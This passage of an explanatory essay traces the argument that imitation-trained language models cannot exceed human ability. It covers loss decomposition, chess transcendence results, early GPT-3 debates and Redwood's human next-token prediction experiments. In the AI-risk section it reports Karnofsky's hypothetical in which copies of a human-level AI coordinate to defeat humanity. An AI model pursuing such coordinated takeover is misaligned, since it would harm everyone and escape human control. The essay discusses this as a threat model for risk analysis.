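# The objection that imitation caps language models at human level: its history and forecast record, 2020 to 2026

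## What the objection claims, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts a huge collection of text well, nearly all of it written by people. Since OpenAI released GPT-3, an early and influential language model, in 2020, people have often objected that a model trained to imitate human writing can at best match it. On this view, more data and a larger model would make the imitation more faithful, but the model would still be no more able than the people it imitates.

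In *Transcendence*, a paper that looks for exceptions to the objection, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that a model trained only to match what humans produced should, at most, match a human expert. As usually stated, the objection combines several claims. Some concern the goal of training, while others concern what text contains or what happens when models learn from text that models wrote. Evidence against one claim may not refute the others. Distinguishing them requires some detail about what training optimises.

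### Next-token prediction

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the real text more probable. This is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is called a base model.

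Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a token is one bit if the model assigned it a probability of 1/2, two bits if the probability was 1/4, and zero if it was 1.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out what this loss consists of. Let *p* be the true distribution, meaning the frequencies with which human writers would continue a given text, and let *q* be the model's distribution. Then, for each position in the text,

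$$\underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w)}_{\text{expected loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

The entropy exists because writers have choices, and no model can remove it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy is a property of the data alone. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one.

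Take a vocabulary of three words and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is". Suppose that half of all writers continue with Canberra, which is correct, a quarter with Sydney and a quarter with Melbourne. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. Three models might do as follows:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Expected loss | Of which divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
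| Prefers Sydney | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Copies the writers' frequencies | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits | 0 |
| Nearly certain of Canberra | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.34 bits | 1.84 bits |

The model that is nearly certain of the truth scores worst, because half the writers are wrong and it gave their words almost no probability. This example illustrates the objection, since cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts what the writers wrote and rewards correct geography only to the extent that the writers know it.

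Two features of the example weaken the objection. First, the frequencies depend on the context. If the preceding page shows that a geography teacher is writing, Canberra becomes far more likely, and a good predictor has to account for that. Also, someone using the second model doesn't have to sample words at the predicted frequencies. If they always take the most probable word, the answer is always Canberra, even though the people the model learned from were wrong half the time.

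For real text the entropy is large. Arora and Goyal quote a formula that researchers fitted to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022, where *N* is the number of internal parameters and *D* the size of the training set:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They interpret the constant 1.61 as the entropy of the text and the other two terms as the divergence. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten roughly halves the divergence but does not change the constant.

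That constant is a limit on how predictable the text is, and how able a model would be on reaching it is disputed. Failures of understanding show up in the divergence. Arora and Goyal use an old test sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader knows that "they" are the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model split evenly between the two readings has a loss of one bit, all of it divergence. They add that nobody can work out the split between entropy and divergence from the text alone, since that requires asking humans how they would have continued it. It is therefore impossible to tell from a falling loss alone how much the model still has to learn.

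### What the later stages optimise

Most people have never used a base model, because developers train their models further before release. Each stage of this training changes what the model is optimised for.

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss on different text. Developers pay people to write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers. Cunningham (2023) notes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that this is still imitation, with more weight on one group of writers. Imitation here means learning from examples of what people wrote or did, with no separate score for whether what they wrote or did worked.

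Reinforcement learning (RL) adds such a score. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In RL from human preferences, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the scores. This trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly, which, as Cunningham points out, can differ from the answers people write.

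In RL on verifiable rewards, the score comes from checking the result, such as whether a number is correct, software passes a test or a formal proof is valid. Training makes passing attempts more likely, whether or not a person would have written or liked them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by humans and generated a hundred million more while interacting with a formal proving system.

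### Five claims, and a sixth that people confuse with them

The everyday objection can mean any of the first five claims below. The sixth is a separate doubt that people often call by the same name.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training-target claim | Predicting human text gives a model no reason to become more able than humans. | A base model does something better than every person whose text it learned from. |
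| Missing-knowledge claim | What no human knows is not in the text, so a model cannot learn it from the text. | A model with only human text to go on states a true result that nobody knew. |
| Recycling claim | Training on model output adds nothing beyond the original human data. | A model becomes more able by training on model output, with no new human data. |
| Imitation-only claim | Imitation by itself stops near human level, though other training may go further. | A model with no training except imitation outdoes the best people across many fields. |
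| Narrow-gains claim | RL exceeds human level only where someone can check the answers, and the gain does not spread. | RL on checkable problems lifts a model above the best people at work that has no such check. |
| Subhuman claim | Language models will not reach human level at all. | A language model does as well as capable people across the range of human intellectual work. |

All six depend on what "human level" means, since the average person, the best specialist and humanity as a whole set very different bars.

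Zhang and colleagues prove the training-target claim under stated assumptions. In their setup, several experts answer the same kinds of question, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. A perfect predictor of this data has a distribution equal to the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

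The proof fails if either of two assumptions is false. The first is that the model gives answers at the frequencies it learned. Users can lower the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest answers, and the model then behaves like a majority vote among its sources. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on the moves of online chess games, with a cap on the players' ratings. At very low temperature, models that had seen only players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. A model that had seen players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The result disproves the strict claim that an imitator cannot outplay its sources, but it is much weaker evidence against the more important claim that imitation caps models at human level. Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, and it works only if a fair share of players already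 choose the good move. A rating of 1500 is also far below that of a strong human player.

The other assumption is that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people write more about what they know, a model can outperform each of its sources overall by answering like whichever one knows the subject. Its knowledge is then broader than any one person's, but in each field it is still no better than the specialist.

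Abreu and colleagues also describe a case relevant to the missing-knowledge claim. If one expert knows the first fact in a chain and another knows the second, a model that has learned both can answer a question that neither expert could. It is less clear whether the model goes beyond what humans know collectively, since the two experts could have talked. The claim's weak point is the step from "no human knows it" to "it is not in the text", because text can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Cunningham gives the hypothetical case of a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has spotted. He said at the time that he had yet to find a crisp question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

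The recycling claim rests on the data processing inequality, the theorem from information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem but dispute how people apply it. Their counterexample is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules and a short learning procedure but no human games. Classical theory implies that it learned next to nothing, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have derived all its play from the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that for real systems, whose computing power is limited, computation can reveal structure that was previously inaccessible to them. They define a measure of that structure but caution that a high value does not guarantee success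 at any particular task. AlphaZero also had a rule for determining who had won, which plain text from a model lacks. The example therefore shows that computation can add something, but not that unfiltered model output does.

Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, defend the imitation-only claim. They write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They also defend the missing-knowledge claim, because new theorems and breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They still expect superhuman agents to come from systems that learn by acting and observing the results, so the imitation-only claim need not imply pessimism about AI. They argue that RL from human preferences has a ceiling too, because a model cannot discover a better strategy if the human rater fails to appreciate it. That ceiling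 may be higher than the one on imitation, since people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, with the caveat that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted.

The narrow-gains claim extends an older pattern. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL systems matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and several video games, but did not move from closed problems with a precise score to open-ended ones. They expect language models to help RL do so. Someone who holds the narrow-gains claim can accept all those victories, and any number of new ones in mathematics and programming, and still expect RL not to make that move.

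The subhuman claim is that language models fall short of people, whereas the five claims above are about whether anything can take them past people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* resembles the imitation objection and uses the same word, but it makes the subhuman claim. It reports on work at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI systems often fail to see new uses for everyday objects, though children can. Eunice Yiu, one of the researchers, compares the systems to a new form of library or search engine. A model that matches a competent professional refutes the subhuman claim but not the other five, because an imitator capped at human level could do the same.

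### Why it matters to arguments about AI risk

Many arguments that AI could be catastrophic depend on superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of any human. If imitation caps ability at human level, a developer would need some other method to reach superintelligence. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast) argues that a very large model trained on human text would simulate human writers extremely accurately but would not simulate superhuman ones. Its author expects attempts to change this to be slow. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers a similar worry, that there is no data above human level to learn from ("the reservoir is empty"), and concludes that the shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

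Others think the cap would be little comfort even if it held. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) supposes an AI that can do only what a person working remotely can. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to some 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He argues that if those copies worked together against humanity, their numbers and resources could be enough to defeat it without superior intelligence. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone could manage so many new workers at once, or find uses for them outside certain sectors. It still finds the takeover conclusion plausible, and does not take it to depend on such large numbers.

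## First statements of the objection, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Even so, it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic if a user included a few worked examples in the prompt. The earliest objections were mostly replies to people who thought GPT-3 was the start of something much bigger.

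Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist and the best known of these optimists, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple networks would become more and more intelligent if developers made them larger and gave them more varied data. His reasoning was that human writing depends on logic, causes and other people's intentions, so a model has to learn about those things to predict it well. He described the stages of this learning with illustrative round numbers. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often letters occur reduces this to about 5 bits, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

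After that the gains are tiny. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always picks "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. The remaining gap between the model and humans consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether a character is alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Gwern argues that these last fractions of a bit, though they look negligible, require the most reasoning.

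Gwern admitted that the argument had long seemed to him like a magic trick. He thought a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing trivia without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss fell about as far as the trend from smaller models implied, and it gained new abilities as the loss fell. Few people agreed at first. Two years later, Gwern recalled much scoffing at GPT-3 as a colossal waste of money for moderate gains.

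His argument covers models only up to human level. He asks how anyone could deny that a model understood if it predicted every text as well as a person could. Someone can accept this and still think that imitation cannot take a model past human level. Most of the first critics, though, doubted that models would even reach human level, and their arguments often mix this doubt with a claim about a ceiling.

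### Byrnes on new concepts

Steven Byrnes, who was then studying brain-like AI in his spare time, made the fullest early argument for a ceiling. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), he asked whether a larger GPT-3 could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad competence of a person. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that passes the text through a fixed sequence of layers (96 in GPT-3) for each token it produces.

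Byrnes started from the premise that any architecture does some calculations efficiently and others badly. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves because DeepMind's engineers programmed this search by hand. A generic network could in principle learn to emulate the search, but he guessed that it might do so a million times more slowly. On this view, more computing power helps only if the method suits the problem. After a discussion with Gwern in the comments, he narrowed his claim from neural networks in general to any one architecture.

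Byrnes thought that the brain understands things by searching through combinations of small models of the world for one that fits. On this view, someone looking at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly find it, because a longer search gives a better result. The same process lets people pick up a new idea after one or two explanations, since only a few versions of it would fit with everything else they know. He suspected that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search, but only within the range that its training text covered.

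If Byrnes is right, language models have two limits. First, a model has a limited number of layers, so if they do the equivalent of the first tenth of a second of human thought, the model never gets to the rest. Second, training changes the model's weights (its internal numbers) slowly, over many examples. His test case was quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. He thought a model could use the concept properly after reading many texts that used it, but doubted that it could do so after a single good explanation, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. He granted that a model adapts quickly to whatever is in its prompt, but thought this could not take it "more than a couple steps of inferential distance" from concepts that people often use in the training text.

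A commenter pointed out that GPT-3 answered some questions correctly only when the prompt led it to talk the problem through. Whatever the model writes becomes input for its next pass, so it can do more thinking than fits in its 96 layers. Byrnes partly agreed. But he said that after the model had developed an idea and written it down, it might need 30 layers to recover the idea when producing the next word, and would have too few left to build on it. Another commenter asked why the remaining 66 layers would be too few, and what would happen in a model with many more. Byrnes conceded that more layers would allow more steps, but still expected a limit. He said a new gadget might depend on 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already has the others. The model would have to store those insights in its weights, much as people store theirs in long-term memory.

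This is a form of the missing-knowledge claim, but Byrnes locates the problem in the learner. A new idea may follow from the text and still be too many steps away for the model to reach. He also sets an unusual ceiling, confining the model to the concepts people commonly use and ideas close to them. No single person commands all those concepts, so the model could know far more than anyone alive and still be unable to found a new science. But physics students do learn quantum capacitance from one good explanation, and a model that couldn't would be worse than people.

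The argument about layers is the weaker of the two. Once a model can write down its steps, that argument depends on how many layers the model needs to recover an idea, which Byrnes had no measurement of. The argument about weights assumes that nobody trains the model on its own discoveries. Byrnes mentioned such training but doubted it would work.

He rated his confidence "very low" and wrote that he had almost deleted the post instead of publishing it. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with all or even most of it.

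### When would a model predict text as well as a person?

If Gwern's argument is right, it matters a great deal when models match people at predicting text. In 2020, someone asked about this date on LessWrong, an internet forum about AI and reasoning, and the discussion produced an estimate with dates from 2027 to 2038. The estimate is Gwern's, since he presents the same calculation as his own in a footnote to the essay.

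It begins with a formula from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper for how loss falls as training uses more computing power. If *x* is the multiple of GPT-3's compute, then

$$\text{loss} = 2.57 \times (3.64 \times 10^3 \times x)^{-0.048}$$

The number 3.64 × 10³ is GPT-3's own training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. With *x* = 1 the loss is 1.73. Gwern had no human score on the same text. He did have some rough comparisons on other data, chiefly LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and they suggested that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. So he put the human loss at half of 1.73, or about 0.86. Solving for *x* gives

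$$x = \frac{(2.57/0.86)^{1/0.048}}{3.64 \times 10^3} \approx \frac{8.0 \times 10^9}{3.64 \times 10^3} \approx 2.2 \times 10^6$$

A model would need about 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3, because increasing compute tenfold cuts the loss by only about a tenth.

Gwern used this to estimate dates in two ways. The first used the growth in compute, which had been doubling every 3.4 months in the largest AI projects. Reaching 2.2 million times as much takes about 21 doublings (Gwern used 22), or roughly six years, which gave him 2027. He added that most people expected the trend to break down soon. The second used cost. GPT-3 had cost around $5 million, so the larger model would have cost some $10 trillion in 2020. If the price of a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, that model would cost about $1 billion in 2038.

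Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, and its result depends heavily on the guess about human loss. With a human loss of 1.0 instead of 0.86, the answer drops from 2.2 million to about 95,000. The estimate also takes the gap between GPT-3 and people largely from LAMBADA but the rate of improvement from general web text, although LAMBADA scores were improving faster. The formula has no term for the entropy of the text, so the predicted loss can fall towards zero. In the later Chinchilla fit, the entropy term alone is nearly twice Gwern's figure for human loss. The two formulas describe different data and aren't strictly comparable, but 0.86 may well be lower than any predictor could reach.

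People on the forum also disagreed about whether skill at predicting text indicated general ability. The person who had asked the question suspected that predicting internet text as well as a human requires human-level general intelligence, in which case both would arrive at the same time. But if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people while lacking common sense, prediction would be a poor guide to general ability, and much larger models might keep serious blind spots. Others thought this quite likely, since a model can improve its predictions a lot through superhuman memory and by noticing whether an author writes "That's" or "That is". Gwern replied that the figures which seemed to show GPT-3 ahead of people came from different collections of text.

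The sceptics about the measure had the stronger case. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) compared the two directly and found people consistently worse at the task than relatively small models. GPT-3 had therefore already passed human level at prediction without reaching human-level ability more broadly. Neither result supports a cap, because the formula has no special feature at the human score and a model that reaches that score can keep improving.

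### Larger models with the same failings

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the benchmark results of the eight models of different sizes in OpenAI's paper and projected them to larger models. He later wrote that, on this projection, matching the error rate of online crowd workers on the benchmarks closest to next-word prediction would take perhaps 10²⁷ operations. That is about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute and roughly 1/700 of Gwern's figure.

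The comments on the post contain an early statement of the training-target claim. One commenter wrote that, in the limit, a model trained on human language would be a perfect model of the average human in its data, so it would reach human performance on every task but not do much better. The commenter was optimistic and offered the claim as a reason to expect models to get as far as people.

A commenter who had helped to build one of the benchmarks disagreed about what such a model would be. He argued that it is trained on found text, written for all kinds of reasons, rather than on examples of people doing the tasks that users will later set, and that it treats a user's instructions as more of the same text. He expected it to go wrong in unusual cases, where a human employee would fall back on an understanding of what the employer wanted. High scores didn't reassure him, because programs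 had analysed the sentences in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, with fewer errors than the human annotators, and researchers still could not say that they had solved syntax. This example counts against inferring human-level ability from a benchmark score, but it leaves open whether a model could exceed that level.

The most careful of the early sceptics wrote under the name nostalgebraist and had read tens of thousands of samples of model output. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, splits the optimists' case into four steps:

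1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it would have to be able to write an advanced mathematics textbook or imitate a panel of leading economists.
4. Models become smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter.

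The post accepts the first three and disputes the fourth. The abilities people care about might appear only when a model's loss is very close to the entropy of text, and getting that close might take a hundred more factors of ten in compute.

The optimists' evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. But in OpenAI's results, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had trained on examples of each task. Either prompting badly understated GPT-3's abilities, or the extra size had added very little. When nostalgebraist compared samples, larger models seemed to go on for longer before failing, but their failures were just as senseless. In one sample, GPT-3 summarised a Harry Potter film and had Dumbledore die, then later appear alive in the hospital wing. Nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would make this kind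 of mistake a little less often, and that future models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

A commenter called janus gave a good reason to think that gradual improvement could become impressive. On a 100-step task where any error is fatal, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time almost never finishes. At 99 percent it finishes about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. In reply, nostalgebraist admitted not having thought of this and suggested what GPT-3 was missing. In this account, much human reasoning feels like an exchange between a "babbler" that produces plausible sentences and a "critic" that rejects most of them. GPT-3 resembles the babbler and cannot take back a bad sentence, so a language model might do best as one part of a larger system.

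That suggestion is close to the imitation-only claim, because the critic supplies a check that imitation lacks. The rest of the post is about speed. It accepts that text prediction eventually leads to most human abilities, which is very different from claiming that imitation imposes a cap. By the time the post appeared in November 2021, its author no longer fully endorsed it.

### Theories and truth

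*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from about January 2022, comes closer to the missing-knowledge claim. Its author thinks that deep networks work mainly by interpolation, filling in between the examples they have seen. A network fitted to points on the curve *y* = *x*² can follow the curve between those points, but it won't discover the rule that extends the curve beyond them. Scientific theories, by contrast, apply beyond the observations that led to them. Galileo found, for example, that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on the mass of the weight. The author doubts that a larger GPT could get such a rule from reading about pendulums, but concedes that people also had pendulums for a long time before anyone found it.

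Its evidence is uneven. GPT-3 scored 35 percent on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing gives 25 percent, but that shows only that it was bad at physics people already knew. An experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon is more relevant. They trained small networks on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The networks were large enough to represent the rules exactly, yet after more than a million examples the smallest design could not learn to predict even two steps ahead. Larger networks did better, so the rule was hard but not impossible to learn. The author also allows for grokking, in which a network suddenly learns an exact rule, but expects it to be rare.

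In *Playing Games with AIs* (2022), Sobieszek and Price argued a version of the training-target claim about truth. They defended GPT-3 against critics who thought it had no grasp of meaning. Its weakness, they said, was that training rewards plausible continuations, and nobody can force such a model to produce only true ones. This is the same problem as in the Canberra and Sydney example, and it leaves open whether a model could work out the truth if something else led it to.

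### Objections about understanding

Two well-known critiques from 2020 often appear alongside these arguments, although neither claims that imitation stops at human level. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) tested the model's common sense. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model does not understand the world it writes about. Better models could prove them wrong by handling such stories as well as any adult, but that would not show whether imitation caps models at human level.

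Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to predict their messages. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but when the other is facing a bear and asks for help, it has nothing useful to offer because it has never connected the words to anything outside the cable. If they are right, such a system lacks something that every competent speaker has. It could still be better than people at some tasks, since chess programs beat grandmasters without understanding language.

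In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the failures that Marcus and Davis had found. Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid them, and thought that enormous training sets at best made up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years, which is a reason to think that it works differently from a human mind. Pinker objected to the question of whether AI could surpass people, because he thought there were as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments, and no single scale on which a machine could become superintelligent. He expected gadgets to keep getting better, and accepted that some of them would exceed people at what they were built to do.

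## The reply that predicting people is harder than being one, 2022 to 2023

GPT-3's first critics mostly doubted that language models would reach human level at all, but by 2023 some people in the industry were more worried about what would come after. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described talking to skilled Google engineers who thought that even enormous networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence", because the internet is itself at human level. The comment appeared under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), the best-known reply to this training-target claim. The post argued that the claim confuses two tasks, because a model in training has to predict sentences that people only had to write, and predicting them can take far more ability.

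### What a predictor has to work out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, built in 2023 on arguments made in 2022. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, janus (the commenter who had worked out how small gains on single steps add up) compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how rocks and animals move but are not themselves rocks or animals. Similarly, one model can write as a child or as a lawyer, and it need not have the limits of either character. Janus thought that what a model could learn depended on all the structure in its training text taken together, and that the ablest writer in that text set no upper bound.

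A short LessWrong post from the same year made the point with chess. Its author had met someone who thought that models trained on human text could never exceed human intelligence, since a model could always succeed by modelling the humans. But the internet contains many games that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, played against itself. Although a human uploaded the games, Stockfish chose the moves, so a model could predict them perfectly only by playing as well as Stockfish. The author claimed only that human authorship of the internet doesn't rule this out, and accepted that the network might be incapable of it.

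Someone who holds the training-target claim can answer that Stockfish's games are not really human writing. Yudkowsky's examples are harder to dismiss because most of them don't involve a superhuman machine. In one, a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow.

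Suppose the primes have three digits and the smaller one always comes first. There are 143 three-digit primes. A model that can't factor, and spreads its probability evenly over them, has a loss of log₂ 143, or about 7.2 bits, on the first prime, while a model that can factor has a loss of zero. The product determines the answer, so the entropy is zero and all 7.2 bits are divergence. Yudkowsky accepted that no GPT would succeed with large primes. He gave a similar example with hash functions, which turn a text into a short scrambled string. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but with a good hash function nobody can in practice recover the text from the string. A model would have to do this to predict the text when the string comes first.

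Ordinary writing has the same feature in a milder form. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model predicting that section from only the introduction and methods would have to know how the experiment turned out. Reporters likewise write about events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

All these cases fit one formula. Let *c* be the text so far, and let *z* be everything off the page that affects the next word, such as what the writer knows, intends or has just measured. The true distribution is then

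$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\;p(w\mid c,z)$$

The writer is in one situation *z* and only has to act in it. A perfect predictor has to work out from the page how likely each situation is and what someone in it would write. If the page doesn't show which situation the writer is in, the remaining uncertainty is part of the text's entropy.

A model that predicts text also has to predict the mistakes in it. Suppose a worksheet shows that a pupil adds each column correctly but forgets to carry, so that 38 + 26 comes out as 54. If the next problem is 27 + 15, the correct answer is 42, but the best prediction is 32. A model that predicts 32 may still know how to add. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress whose ability to guess and perform a person's errors doesn't make her as error-prone as that person. He adds that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while the model gets one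 pass through its layers for each token.

The loss decomposition shows that the training-target claim is false as a statement about what training rewards, because the incentive to improve continues past human level. Human readers can't factor large numbers at a glance or foresee the results of most experiments, so a model that predicts as well as a skilled reader still has divergence left, and training keeps rewarding it for reducing that divergence.

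### How well people predict text

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how far human readers fall short of the best possible prediction, or at least of what models already achieve. For *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, they built a website where people guessed each token of a random web page, seeing the right answer before moving on to the next. The sixty participants were either Redwood staff and advisers or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour.

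The players guessed the next token correctly in 29 percent of 18,530 attempts. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same data, although the first write-up, a 2022 forum post titled *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave its score as 49 percent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about 1/1,400 of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 percent.

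Part of the gap may come from tokenization, which splits words in ways people find unnatural. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but they couldn't tell whether this was because split words had confused people or because the filter had also removed rare names, whose frequencies models estimate well.

Guessing the likeliest token is also not quite what models train for, since the loss depends on the whole distribution. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment recovered the one that matters, the probability *h* that a person gives to the true token *y*, from comparisons:

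$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_x \frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

In the example of Australia's capital, someone who finds Sydney and Melbourne each half as likely as Canberra has ratios of 1, ½ and ½. These add up to 2, so the probability of Canberra is ½. To avoid asking about every token, the researchers drew the alternatives from the language model GPT-2 small and corrected for how often it proposed each one. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, each time choosing one of eleven probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. On this measure, too, people did worse than every model, including a two-layer toy network.

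The second result is less reliable. The method assumes everyone has the same distribution in mind, it used only 120 passages, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. It also penalises people for being bad at stating probabilities, which is different from being bad at language. The simple guessing game has none of these problems and supports the same conclusion.

These measurements removed most of the basis for Gwern's 2020 estimate of when models would match people. That estimate relied mainly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Researchers often report such scores as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 8 is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI had put people at 1 to 2 on LAMBADA and GPT-3 at 3, but it cited no source for the human figure, which Shlegeris and colleagues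 think was an educated guess. LAMBADA also tests only words that depend on broad context, which is where people do best.

Another comparison in circulation gave people a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. The human figure rested on even weaker evidence, because no one in the 2017 study it came from predicted any words. The researchers asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of the weak models of the day, and extended it far beyond those models to the point where human sentences would fall.

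In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used human guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. This corresponds to a perplexity of 7 to 60 per token, which is lower than Redwood's estimate for people. But Shannon was estimating the entropy of English, which is a limit for an ideal predictor, and he had only two guessers. A later experiment on the same text measured how well people predicted the next letter by having them bet on it. A commenter on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* pointed out that this gave a higher figure, consistent with Redwood's.

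Other commenters thought the comparison unfair, because people who lose to Go programs have trained for years, while the players in this game had practised for a few hours at most. One commenter argued that the brain predicts language very well internally and that an unfamiliar computer game can't measure that ability. Nobody, the commenter said, would judge GPT-3 by wiring it to a robot body and making it play without training. Someone replied that a similar excuse could be made for any contest between people and machines. The brain may well make better predictions than people can report, but the commenter's main evidence was that people are better than GPT-3 at mathematics and writing. That is weak evidence if people do those things by some means other than predicting text.

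Research on reading does not need the game, because adults have decades of practice at reading and their expectations affect how they read. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word in recent years, their predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than people do.

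Even GPT-2 predicts text better than people do, but it writes far worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to allow for all of them. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and writing, but it also shows that we can't infer a system's general ability from its success at a task people find hard.

### From a hard task to an able model

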